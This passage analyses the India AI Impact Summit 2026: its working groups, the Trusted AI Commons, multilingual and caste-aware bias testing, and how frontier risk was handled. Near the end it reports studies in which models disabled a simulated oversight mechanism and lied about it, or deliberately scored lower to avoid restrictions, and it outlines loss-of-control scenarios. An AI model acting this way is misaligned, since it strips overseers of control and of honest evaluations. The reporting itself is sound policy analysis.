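The groups worked from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a guide to the summit's documents. Each held a main meeting in a different Indian city and let people join online. The first was in Chennai on 10 and 11 December and the last were in Hyderabad and, provisionally, Bengaluru in the second half of January. The groups' web pages also had a form for suggestions of up to 2,000 characters.

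The working group on economic growth met in Lucknow on 12 January, and by 10 February the EU's member states had a draft declaration that mentioned the group's commons. Officials in a small ministry would have had only about four weeks to react to anything they heard in Lucknow.

Governments could join whichever of the groups' documents they liked and merely take note of the others in the declaration.

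| Group | Indian co-chair | Foreign co-chairs | Main outputs and their endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | T. G. Sitharam | Philippines, Rwanda | Skilling principles (24 countries and organisations); Equitable AI Transitions Playbook (no count) |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Rajesh Aggarwal | Switzerland, Nigeria | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI (20 countries and UNICEF) |
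| Safe and Trusted AI | Balaraman Ravindran | Brazil, Japan | Trusted AI Commons (22 countries); Guidance Note on AI Governance (22 countries) |
| Science | Abhay Karandikar | Canada, Singapore | Network of AI for Science Institutions (19 countries) |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Pankaj Agarwal | France | Resilience principles (22 countries); Playbook on Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure (no count) |
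| Democratizing AI Resources | Saurabh Garg | Egypt, Kenya | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI (25 countries and organisations) |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Debjani Ghosh | Netherlands, Indonesia | Global AI Impact Commons (no count) |

Other accounts give slightly different numbers. An earlier count for the skilling principles was 23, and Kulkarni counts 22 for the charter, while Singh and colleagues count 25. Some governments probably joined late, as some did with the declaration.

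### Skills and jobs

The Human Capital group produced two main documents. The skilling principles set out aims that governments can share. The Equitable AI Transitions Playbook, which the group made with the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), is meant to help governments plan for the effects of AI on work.

Central Bureau of Communication's *Mann ki Baat* (2026), an Indian government publication, describes the playbook as a roadmap for protecting workers' rights as industries adopt AI. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, adds that the playbook is meant to support communities as well as individual workers. This purpose is wider than retraining and partly answers the complaint that the summit ignored job losses.

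The ILO's involvement matters because unions and employers sit alongside governments in its governing bodies. Northeast Herald's *Big AI decisions incoming* reports that the group's own meeting, in Guwahati on 5 and 6 January, was about education, skilling and readiness for work. Without the ILO, a group with that agenda might have treated job losses only as a shortage of training.

Indian officials still leaned towards that view after the summit. *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the government's e-governance division (NeGD), summarises a government web programme in March on which two officials discussed the results. They said that AI might cause disruption in the short term but was fundamentally a tool for raising productivity, and they expected reskilling to open up new opportunities, as it had after earlier changes in technology.

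If they are right, the skilling principles are the more important document. But a clerk who loses a job at 50 may not benefit from opportunities that appear ten years later. In that case the playbook would be more useful, provided it covers support for people between jobs as well as courses. Kulkarni also credits the group with a workforce management framework called A.N.A.V. and says the playbook and the principles give governments "actionable frameworks", though no government has to act on them.

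Money is a more basic limit for countries that can't afford to retrain their workers. A playbook doesn't increase their training budgets, although it can usefully keep them from wasting money on the wrong courses.

### An alliance for inclusion

The inclusion group proposed the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, a voluntary platform for governments and others who want AI to work for people it now serves badly. South Centre quotes its purpose as advancing "concrete initiatives that harness AI for inclusion and social empowerment", which are meant to widen access to services, jobs and other opportunities across languages, abilities, genders, places and cultures. The group's Indian co-chair, Rajesh Aggarwal, runs the government department for people with disabilities.

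The declaration describes something more modest, a platform for exchanging knowledge and practices. For example, a ministry might want a benefits service that blind people can use by voice in a language with few speakers. Through such a platform, it could learn how another country designed and tested a similar service. A concrete initiative could pay for recordings of the language, or bring several countries together to commission one system. South Centre doesn't name any initiative that the Alliance has begun, so on the evidence from May, the Alliance was closer to the platform described in the declaration.

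UNICEF's membership is encouraging because the agency has staff in many of the countries concerned and has run programmes there. But the Alliance covers so many kinds of exclusion that its members could all be active without working on the same thing. Its work would be easier to judge if it focused on a few narrow projects, such as speech tools for people who can't read.

The most tangible result for inclusion, a handheld device that recognises objects and answers spoken questions in several languages, came from outside the group. India's state language programme, Bhashini, and the non-profit Current AI demonstrated the prototype at the summit, released its design as open source and invited start-ups to improve it.

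### A network for science

The science group began with the problem that many laboratories lack the compute, data or trained people to use AI, which is speeding up work such as mapping protein structures and forecasting climate risks. IndiaAI's *Science Working Group* warns that these shortages could concentrate discovery in a few places and leave everyone else as "dependent users". It also says that poor transparency makes results harder to reproduce.

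The group's answer was the Network of AI for Science Institutions. MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry, explains that this is a virtual network on a shared digital platform. It is to connect universities and companies that want to use AI for experiments, modelling and discovery, mainly in applied fields. Singapore lists six objectives:

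- build a community of people who use AI in science
- share good practices and examples
- strengthen research systems
- pool resources and publish results openly
- widen participation
- help partners find each other and find funding

Most of these activities need little more than a website, a mailing list and someone to organise meetings, but they could still help a researcher in a small country find a collaborator abroad. Pooling resources is harder, because a laboratory with scarce computing time would have to give some of it to researchers it doesn't know. What institutions in the 19 initial member countries are willing to share matters more than the number of countries.

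Singapore says the network will add to existing scientific partnerships by acting as a "connective layer" between them. This is sensible, since scientists already have plenty of international bodies. But it will also make the network hard to evaluate, because two member laboratories that publish a paper together might well have met without it.

### The Global AI Impact Commons

The economic growth group produced the Global AI Impact Commons, which had the most content of the working groups' platforms. It launched with more than 80 "impact stories", accounts of AI systems already in use, from over 30 countries.

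The repository is meant to address what Singh and colleagues call "pilot purgatory". A health ministry might test a diagnostic tool successfully in a few clinics but never expand its use because nobody has planned or paid for a wider rollout. Meanwhile, a neighbouring country with the same disease and shortage of doctors starts its own trial from scratch. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* attributes the failure of such projects to spread to several causes, including unequal resources, systems that don't work together and badly aligned incentives. The repository mainly addresses one of the causes, the lack of shared knowledge.

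Every entry follows the same format. It gives the system's results, the partners and the measures used to judge its impact. It also covers the technology, money and staff that a successful rollout required, and how far another country could copy or adapt the system. The details on rollout and reuse are the most useful, because press releases about successful pilots rarely include the number of staff needed to keep the software working.

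Singh and colleagues give the example of Adalat AI, whose tools Indian courts use. According to its entry, Adalat AI succeeded partly because it needs only modest resources and partly because of the common law tradition that India shares with several African countries. Officials in other countries can use these reasons to judge whether the system might suit their own courts.

It's a good example of what an entry should contain, but it doesn't show that the Commons works. The Commons is supposed to keep projects from getting stuck at the pilot stage, and as of April, Adalat AI was still at that stage in Africa. Singh and colleagues also don't say that the Commons led to the African pilots.

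The common format is meant to give governments a "shared vocabulary" for impact, so that they can compare systems across countries and languages. Ghosh's group had found that no common standard existed. A format helps with this, but it can't make the measurements comparable. The developers of two tutoring apps may both report better learning even though one tested pupils after a month and the other after a year. Someone would have to check the figures and probably ask developers to measure the same things in the same way.

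### Will anyone use it?

Carnegie India, where Singh and her colleagues work, advised the group and contributed to the Commons. They had strong reason to want the project to look good, so their praise for its design is less persuasive than their doubts.

They worry most about upkeep. Somebody has to verify new submissions, correct old entries and adjust the categories as the technology changes. They expect the Commons to become an unreliable archive if it lacks a permanent institution and stable funding. In the introduction to the collection, they mention the risk that the Commons will join a "growing catalogue of well-intentioned but underutilized multilateral initiatives".

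They also want it to include failures, meaning systems that missed their goals, harmed users or closed down. Their case is strong. If ten states try a chatbot for farmers and one succeeds, a collection of successes will include only that one, and a ministry reading it would badly overestimate its own chances.

Getting those entries will be difficult, because few officials or companies want to publicise a failure. The Commons would probably have to accept anonymous reports or commission its own evaluations. It is also meant to showcase successes, which leaves little room for failures. According to an Elets eGov interview before the summit, the group's two main messages were that users should be able to build on proven applications and that the world needed more ways to recognise and showcase what AI had achieved.

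Singh and colleagues say the Commons aims to provide access to AI "resources and artefacts" as well as stories about AI systems. A foreign team can start building if an entry includes code, data or a test set. If the entry has only a description, the team will know who developed the system but will still have to contact them and negotiate a contract.

The summit also produced six casebooks, on health, energy, education, agriculture, gender empowerment and accessibility. Kulkarni says they cover more than 170 deployed systems, about twice as many as the Commons had at launch. The World Health Organization worked on the health volume, the International Energy Agency on energy and UN Women on gender. These organisations have permanent staff who know their fields and would be well placed to check the Commons' entries. Otherwise governments will have two overlapping collections: the casebooks,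 which can't be updated, and the Commons, which may not be.

### The expert groups' papers

Five expert engagement groups worked alongside the seven intergovernmental ones. Kulkarni identifies papers from two of the expert groups, on data and on climate. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* also lists papers on child safety and on "human flourishing", which may have come from the other three. Kulkarni says the child safety paper sets out safeguards against AI-related risks to children, a subject Modi raised in his speech.

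The data group's paper, *New Deal for Data*, makes the most contentious proposal, which is that data rules should focus on punishing actual harm instead of keeping data scarce. This would help a start-up that currently spends months getting permission to use the health records or farm data it needs to train a model.

The drawback is that people have to discover a harm before anyone can punish it. If an automated system cuts off a family in Telangana from subsidised food, the family may never learn which data caused the mistake. Rules on collecting and sharing data can prevent some of these cases. The proposal would be safer in a country where regulators regularly inspect such systems and people can demand an explanation.

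IndiaAI's list of what the groups produced is also incomplete. It has a dozen documents, including the declaration, but leaves out *New Deal for Data* and both playbooks. One of those, the Equitable AI Transitions Playbook, is perhaps the most practical document of all for a labour ministry.

### Who keeps the platforms running

Of the four platforms, only the Global AI Impact Commons clearly had contents when the summit ended. The Trusted AI Commons, a planned collection of tools for checking AI systems, had 22 partner countries but had not yet formally launched. In May, South Centre still described the Alliance as something the summit had "proposed". It is unclear which of the four were running by late 2026.

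It is also unclear who maintains them and who pays for them. Indian officials described the Global AI Impact Commons in March as a "dynamic repository", but a month later Singh and colleagues wrote that it still needed an institutional home and funding. Singapore's factsheet doesn't name a host or a budget for the science network. Its mention of "funding linkages" suggests that members will have to look for money themselves.

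The summit series has no permanent secretariat to take over the platforms. India has the strongest interest in maintaining them, and the Global AI Impact Commons would cost very little compared with the chips the government is buying. Switzerland co-chaired the inclusion group and will host the next summit, so it is well placed to ask in Geneva what the Alliance has done. But its influence as host will last about a year, and a repository needs editors for much longer than that.

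South Centre would connect the summit's results to the UN, which already has permanent staff and a process for AI under the Global Digital Compact. The UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance could take up the summit's work and reduce overlap between the many international forums. In New Delhi, António Guterres also called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data, computing power and local AI industries in developing countries. A small part of that would cover the upkeep of all four platforms, but the fund would depend on voluntary contributions.

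The United States would presumably object to a larger UN role, given what Kratsios said about the Global Dialogue. The declaration needed American support to be a diplomatic success, but a repository of farming and health projects doesn't need it. Because participation is optional, the countries that joined a platform could hand it to a UN agency while everyone else stayed out. This might even appeal to the EU, which reportedly worries about duplicating UN work.

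### Many documents, few endorsers

The seven documents and platforms with published counts have about 155 endorsements in total, an average of fewer than two for each of the declaration's 92 endorsers. No single document has much more than a quarter as many endorsers as the declaration. No single result has endorsements from most of the 100 or more countries that the Press Information Bureau counted as engaging with the groups.

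Support for the documents looks even weaker without the organisers. If India and its 13 co-chairs all endorsed every document, they made up more than half of each one's endorsers, and only five to eleven other countries signed up. The organisers' true share may be lower, because at least one co-chair, Nigeria, did not endorse the summit's declaration.

Making the documents opt-in let the groups produce something more specific than the declaration. A government that rejects global governance of AI was unlikely to approve a guidance note on AI governance, and there would probably have been no note if all 92 endorsers had needed to agree on it. Instead, 22 countries could go ahead without the rest. International projects often start with small groups of willing countries, and others can join once they see results.

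How much the low endorsement numbers matter also depends on the product. Any labour ministry can read the playbook, and any health ministry can copy a project from the Global AI Impact Commons, whether or not its government endorsed them, so the number of users would be a much better measure for these two. Endorsements matter more for the science network and the Alliance, because a country that stays out contributes no laboratories, money or expertise. The skilling principles fall somewhere in between, because a government can follow them without endorsing them and may endorse them without changing anything.

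## What "safe and trusted AI" meant in New Delhi

The Safe and Trusted AI group continued the work begun at Bletchley Park on tools for testing AI systems. Governments and companies had also agreed at Bletchley that states would test the next generation of models before release, as Singh and colleagues recount, but neither of the group's two products commits anyone to such tests. The group's members mainly wanted people in developing countries to be able to check the AI they were about to use for failures that a developer in California might never notice. Dangers from frontier AI came up mostly in other sessions.

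### The group's task

The group held its main meeting in December 2025 at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai where the group's Indian chair, Balaraman Ravindran, runs the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI). He gave the group two aims, according to IIT Madras (2025). One was "equitable access to AI safety resources", which led to the Trusted AI Commons. The other was to recommend governance guidelines, which became the Guidance Note on AI Governance.

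Only governments and international organisations could be members. But the agenda for the December meeting, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), also listed speakers from Microsoft, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Ravindran told Carnegie India that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all supported the idea of a commons, and that he and his co-chairs from Brazil and Japan never disagreed about the substance of either product. This agreement was probably due partly to how little the group asked of anyone. Ravindran said that almost none of the countries behind the guidance note would have supported a prescriptive one.

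The group and its partners worried mostly about harms that people meet in ordinary use. Governments are introducing AI into hospitals, schools and courts in places where institutions are weak and many people read poorly, so a mistake is less likely to be caught. They also worried about fraud, since scammers can use a cloned voice to persuade someone to transfer money. When Singh and Ravindran discussed which risk gets too little attention, he chose emotional dependence on AI. He mentioned a study in which people who had been rude to someone online were less likely to apologise after discussing the incident with an AI model, because the model took their side. He wondered what this would do to children.

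### Passing in English and failing elsewhere

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example in New Delhi of how a safety test can go wrong. Suppose a health ministry wants to offer pregnant women a chatbot. One test message is "My waters have broken", and the chatbot passes if it tells the woman to get medical help at once. A good model will probably pass in English. But Sibande explained that in some African languages, women describe this with words that literally mean "thrown away water". A model that takes the phrase literally may miss the emergency and fail.

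Translating the English test might not reveal the problem. Translation software might turn "waters have broken" into a phrase that the model recognises but no woman would use. The chatbot would then pass the test in both languages but still misunderstand real patients. Sibande's example is an anecdote, so it doesn't show how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to collect the phrases women actually use, test the model on them and compare its answers with those it gives in English.

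Bias tests have a similar weakness. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias discusses a widely used test called BBQ ("bias benchmark for question answering"). It covers nine kinds of bias, including age, gender, race and religion, but not caste. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still assume that a person with a low-caste surname cleans drains for a living. It could make this mistake in English too, since the missing knowledge is about Indian society.

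Researchers who adapted BBQ for India had to do a lot of work before they could test a single model:

1. They went through the original question templates by hand, removing some, changing others and adding new ones.
2. Human annotators checked that the templates made sense in India.
3. The researchers translated them into seven Indian languages.
4. Human translators checked the automated translations.
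5. The researchers developed new ways of scoring the answers.

They could run the experiments only after that, using a second language model to evaluate the answers. Seven languages is about a third of India's 22 official ones, and the country has more than 120 in all.

Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa who do *AI assurance*, the work of assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. She concludes that tools from rich countries may work poorly in developing ones. Tests for toxic language can miss the coded words people use to express hatred in a particular country, and tests of software for detecting AI-generated media have not accounted for the poor-quality video common in many places. Access to a commercial model for testing can also cost thousands of dollars. Twenty interviews can't establish how common each problem is.

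The best argument for a commons is that a hospital in Sri Lanka shouldn't have to build a bias test in Tamil from scratch if another team has already spent months on one. The companies that signed the summit's voluntary commitments promised to strengthen their testing in under-represented languages, which could add to the supply of tests.

### How the Trusted AI Commons should work

The Framework for the Trusted AI Commons is the group's plan for an online repository that anyone can use, designed especially for countries with few resources. CPPR, an Indian think tank, lists what it would collect:

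- tools and benchmarks for evaluating AI systems
- frameworks for *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave
- instruments for auditing systems
- methods for reducing bias

The repository is "federated", which usually means contributors keep and maintain their own tools while a central site helps people find them. India would host a small secretariat, and a steering group would meet informally twice a year. Contributions would come from voluntary networks. A government could take what it needed and adapt it to its own laws, but would not have to use any of it.

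The first organised source of tools was a call for submissions that the OECD launched at the summit on 17 February. Its partners were Mozilla, the French developer Mistral AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, the summit's organisers and ROOST, a non-profit that makes open-source safety tools. They invited practitioners, researchers and developers worldwide to submit, by 31 March, open-source tools for measuring or monitoring AI systems. The OECD would add selected tools to its existing Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, and the submissions would also inform the Commons. Members of the Global Partnership on AI supported this plan in the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co Chairs* (2026). In return, the OECD has agreed to list the Commons' resources, so users could find a tool through either site.

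The organisers compared the project to the early days of personal computers, when open-source antivirus software let people without expertise protect themselves. The comparison works for access to the tools but less well for their use. Antivirus software can identify an infected file, but a bias score means little until someone decides how much bias is acceptable in, say, a system that ranks applicants for public housing.

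It is unclear how anyone will check the tools. The OECD said it would feature "selected" submissions, so there is some screening. Its catalogue also lets users describe their experience with a tool, which can help buyers choose but is closer to a product review than to independent validation. If the checking is poor, a ministry may rely on a badly translated test and approve a system it would otherwise have treated with suspicion.

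Ravindran's model for the Commons is MLCommons, which AI companies fund to maintain shared benchmarks and independent test suites. Its president, Peter Mattson, gave a keynote at the December meeting. MLCommons is already working on tests for under-represented languages, which shows that competitors can cooperate on this. Unlike MLCommons, the Trusted AI Commons has no money to develop tests. Ravindran said in June that governments hadn't committed enough for any development work, so the Commons would start by making other people's tools easier to find. He hopes that once people see which tools are missing, researchers will build them.

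By February, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons, according to CPPR. The countries included Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Singapore, but not the United States. The help that Britain's institute gave with the call for tools is the clearest sign of continuity with Bletchley. Nigeria also endorsed the Commons, so its absence from the declaration's list probably does not mean that it had no interest in the summit's work.

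The Commons still hadn't launched in June. Ravindran said that his colleagues had begun gathering resources, that he understood India would host the site and that an announcement would come soon. "We are still recovering from the summit's impact," he added. It is unclear whether the site has opened since.

CPPR's Varsha Radhakrishnan considers the Commons the group's most substantial result. She thinks shared benchmarks would really help a government such as Nigeria's or Tanzania's check an AI system for fairness before buying it, but she warns that a repository won't earn people's trust if nobody has to audit the systems in use. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* similarly argues that democratising trust and safety takes "more than narrow technical tools" and also depends on legal and social institutions. Both are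 right about the limits, since a welfare office that wrongly cuts off families could download an excellent audit tool and never run it.

### From "safety" to "trusted"

In December the project was called the AI Safety Commons. Mattson's keynote had that title, as did a panel and a closed-door roundtable on the same day. By 10 February it had become the Trusted AI Commons. Singh and colleagues still used the old name in April, which makes it look as if there were two projects.

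The platform's contents changed much less than its name. In December the organisers proposed to collect datasets, benchmarks, tools, best practices and governance protocols. The declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs published describes a platform for "technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices". Only the governance protocols are clearly missing, and the separate guidance note partly covers those.

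Ravindran defends the wider term. He told Carnegie India that trust is broader than safety because AI should be safe and people should also see it as safe. But people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and Dias found high trust, often with overreliance, in several developing countries. A good test there may need to make people less confident, and an organisation that wants to encourage adoption may be reluctant to publish such a result.

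Indian officials still used the word "safe". In July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, the junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting that India wanted AI to be "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", IANS reported. His wording is consistent with DGA Group's report that outside pressure softened parts of the declaration, though it doesn't show who objected to the word.

### The paper on children

*AI and Child Safety*, which Kulkarni describes as a set of safeguards, is on IndiaAI's official list of outcomes. The paper almost certainly came from an expert group that MeitY formed on the subject. Gaurav Aggarwal, a volunteer with the Indian software think tank iSPIRT, chaired the group. Childlight (2026), a research institute that studies child sexual abuse, supported it together with Space2Grow, an Indian child protection organisation.

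Aggarwal told a session at the summit that policymakers should talk about "child well-being" instead of "child safety", so that they would help children flourish online as well as protect them from harm. He wanted lawmakers to give parents a proper role in making policy and to require companies to design for children's well-being. These demands were firmer than most of what governments agreed that week, although his change of wording sounds like another retreat from "safety". Participants in the same discussions also suggested a child safety observatory and a youth advisory council, according to The Tribune's *Generative AI can be made safer for children, says expert*.

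Outlook India's *AI India Impact Summit* reported that experts at the summit put the number of children who faced technology-facilitated abuse in 2024 at 300 million. That figure covers technology in general, so it doesn't measure how much AI adds to the problem. Chitra Iyer, who runs Space2Grow, said the expert group had sent the ministry detailed recommendations and that a working group there was reviewing them. The recommendations were still only advice when the summit ended.

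S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, was more upbeat. At a session UNICEF helped organise, he said people should look at AI's effect on children's future with understanding, not fear. In July, UNICEF launched an international coalition on children's rights and AI with France and Spain (UNICEF, *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The coalition provides a forum for the subject outside the summit series, whatever the Indian ministry decides.

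### A research network for the Global South

On the Friday of the summit, five organisations launched a network to study how AI systems behave in developing countries. The founders are the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, CeRAI, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. They introduced the network as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, though it appears in the session's title as the Global South AI Safety Research Network.

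Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Local organisations can meanwhile find problems that laboratory tests miss, because they work where people use the systems. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) gives her five projects for the first year:

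- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- guidelines for public procurement
- better evaluation methods, starting with AI's effects on labour markets
- tests of whether AI tools give doctors and other clinicians useful health information

The procurement project may be the most important. Developing countries can rarely regulate a foreign developer, but a health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that hasn't passed a test in the languages its patients speak. The risk of losing government contracts would also help with a problem that Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant raised at the launch, that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

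The gender project addresses harms that standard tests are unlikely to cover. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, gave the example of a farming assistant with a man's voice. She said it could increase the risk of violence in households where men control what women do. Her example is speculative, but a developer could check it cheaply before release by asking women in a few villages.

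The work is hardest to scale across languages. Africa has more than 2,000, and Chair's organisation works on 50. Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's work on responsible AI, asked how careful evaluation with local communities could extend to thousands of languages and continue as models change. The network has no answer yet, and five projects can cover only a small part of the problem.

Ravindran pointed out that several similar networks were starting at the same time, including in Africa and China, and asked them to coordinate. His network has the IndiaAI Mission's approval but no government backing. That gives its researchers more freedom to criticise official systems, though they will have to raise their own money. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the launch "timely but also late". He said Kenya was the only country from the Global South in the international group of AI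 safety institutes.

### India's AI Safety Institute

India's own institute is hard to define. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes it as a "hub and spoke" institute that the IndiaAI Mission incubates. Universities, companies and other partners join the hub and take up projects. The institute's research is supposed to use Indian data and reflect the country's languages and cultures. The working group wanted something similar for the Global South as a whole.

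The government chose eight projects in a first round and five more in a second, from over 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). One, Saakshya, is a deepfake detector from the engineering universities IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras. Others deal with cloned voices, bias in medical AI and *machine unlearning* (removing particular information from a trained model). These tools would be natural early entries for the Commons.

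It is much less clear whether an institute exists beyond the projects. In February the government still listed it among the bodies India was establishing. According to a summary of a July press release on Ease My Prep, a site for civil service exam candidates, India had set it up. Then, on 1 October, the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The most likely explanation is that India funds a network of researchers but doesn't yet have an organisation that tests AI models for risk and develops the science of measuring it, which is what the newspaper meant by an institute.

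This would also explain why the institute's own contribution to the summit is hard to find. CeRAI hosted the working group, the IndiaAI Mission coordinated the documents, and the safety institute that helped launch the call for tools was Britain's. India could run a conference that way, but it has also offered to host the secretariat of the Commons, and the secretariat will need someone who can tell a good test from a bad one.

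## How much room was left for catastrophic risk

The working group on safe and trusted AI dealt mostly with failures in everyday use. Catastrophic risk came up elsewhere, in a scientific report, the chief executives' speeches and a few side events, but not in the declaration. Critics thought these summits should address it because no government can contain it alone.

### What the word count shows

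Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration and none in New Delhi's. Sunil Abraham counted "safe" and "safety" across each summit's main documents and got 82, 38, 6 and 0, in chronological order. The totals depend heavily on the method, but both counts show a decline.

Abraham's other counts show that France removed most of the language about frontier risk a year before India removed the rest. "Risk" and "risks" fell from 57 at Bletchley to 26 in Seoul, 1 in Paris and none in New Delhi. References to frontier models fell from 44 at Bletchley to 15 in Seoul and none in Paris. His table has at least one mistake, because he found no form of "open" in the New Delhi text, but the copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade mentions open-source applications. He is right about "safety", "risk" and "frontier".

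Part of the decline may come from the number of governments that had to agree. Ten rich countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul declaration, while 90 countries endorsed New Delhi's. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the United States, China and India all accepted the 15 references at Bletchley.

Counting words in the declaration can't show what governments thought or did outside the text. India's government published a declaration that doesn't use the word "safety", but in the same month Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of the summit, used it seven times in a foreword of fewer than 200 words to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and said India had "a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts".

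### The scientific report

More than 100 experts contributed to the report, the second edition of the assessment that governments requested at Bletchley Park. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that advised the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, but the writers controlled the text. They made no policy recommendations. While the summits were becoming broader, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping subjects such as bias, privacy and the environment that the first edition had covered.

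AI models can now give detailed help with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, a skill usually learned through hands-on practice. It is much harder to find out whether this help would let a novice make a weapon, because a direct test could break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers instead test people on harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and compare those who have an AI model with those who have only the internet.

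Early studies of this kind found little or no benefit, but they were small and soon out of date. A more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Some experts still think most novices would fail to get the equipment and materials or carry out the procedures.

The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, because criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in them. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Attackers had so far mostly used AI to work faster and on a larger scale, not to invent new kinds of attack. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell which side would gain more. A defender such as a power company is at a disadvantage because it needs to know a tool is reliable before using it, while a criminal can just try it.

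*Loss of control* means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. The system would have to be able to undermine human oversight and tend to do so, and people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

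Laboratory studies have produced early signs of the relevant behaviour. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. These settings were artificial, and the instruction in the first study practically encouraged bad behaviour. But the lower scores in the other studies support Bengio's worry about relying on pre-release tests.

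Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of late 2025 could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks. This finding is the most likely to become outdated soon, because the length of the tasks that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The United States had supported the first edition of the report but not this one. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department, which appeared in the 2025 edition, did not explain why. It may have disliked the contents or simply have been withdrawing from another international project. The practical effect was small, because American researchers helped write the report and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. The political effect was larger, because China,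 India and the EU nominated advisers and the United States, which has the most important frontier developers, did not.

Bengio presented the findings in New Delhi on 20 February, in a one-hour morning session. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, worried that attacks on groups of AI agents could easily get out of control. She also thought that badly targeted rules could give citizens "a false promise" of protection. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* reported warnings from experts in the discussion that governments may be unprepared for machines that act on their own. Teo was the only minister on the panel, which included no Indian officials despite Vaishnaw's foreword.

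### The chief executives' warnings

The week's most dramatic predictions came from people who sell AI. On Thursday, when the organisers kept the public out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall that Perrigo described as more than half empty.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He warned of a global totalitarian regime and said the way to prevent one was to democratise and decentralise AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, could arrive within five years. A year earlier he had expected it in five to ten.

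Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that advanced AI might bring India economic growth of 25% a year, compared with 10% in rich countries, though he conceded that these numbers might "sound absurd". Perrigo lists him among the executives who warned of perilous changes, but reports his growth forecast in more detail than his warnings.

These forecasts are weak evidence about when such systems will arrive, because a company that expects to transform the world is more attractive to customers and investors. All three men spent most of their speeches on India's potential, its digital infrastructure and its technology workforce. But governments that gave the forecasts even some weight would have had to consider that they might have only a few annual summits left in which to prepare. Altman's couple of years would end at about the time of the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates, and Hassabis's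 five years would end in early 2031.

Altman's remedy of spreading the technology also suited his hosts, who wanted wider access to AI. It could keep one government or company from monopolising AI, but it would not stop a widely available model from helping someone make a virus, one of the main dangers Bengio had come to talk about.

### Side events and the testing network

AI Safety Connect organised the largest programme on frontier risk. According to ANI's *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026), it planned three events, and other sessions covered parts of the subject:

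- **18 February:** a full day of talks, with nine panels and demonstrations of tools for testing AI. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services sent speakers.
- **19 February:** an evening on how companies could coordinate on safety.
- **20 February:** a panel for ministers at the main venue, on the same day as Bengio's presentation and the launch of a research network for the Global South.
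- **During the week:** an OECD session on reporting under the Hiroshima process. *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory’s activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists the disclosure of risks among its topics.

The first day had the most direct discussion of catastrophic risk. Bengio told Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, that AI would be capable of most human cognitive tasks "in a matter of years, not decades". Eileen Donahoe, a former American envoy for digital freedom, argued that people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it to be reliable and safe, which India's organisers could accept. Amitabh Kant, India's former chief G20 negotiator, kept to the organisers' theme and told the same audience that AI was "not fit for purpose" if women, farmers and students didn't use it.

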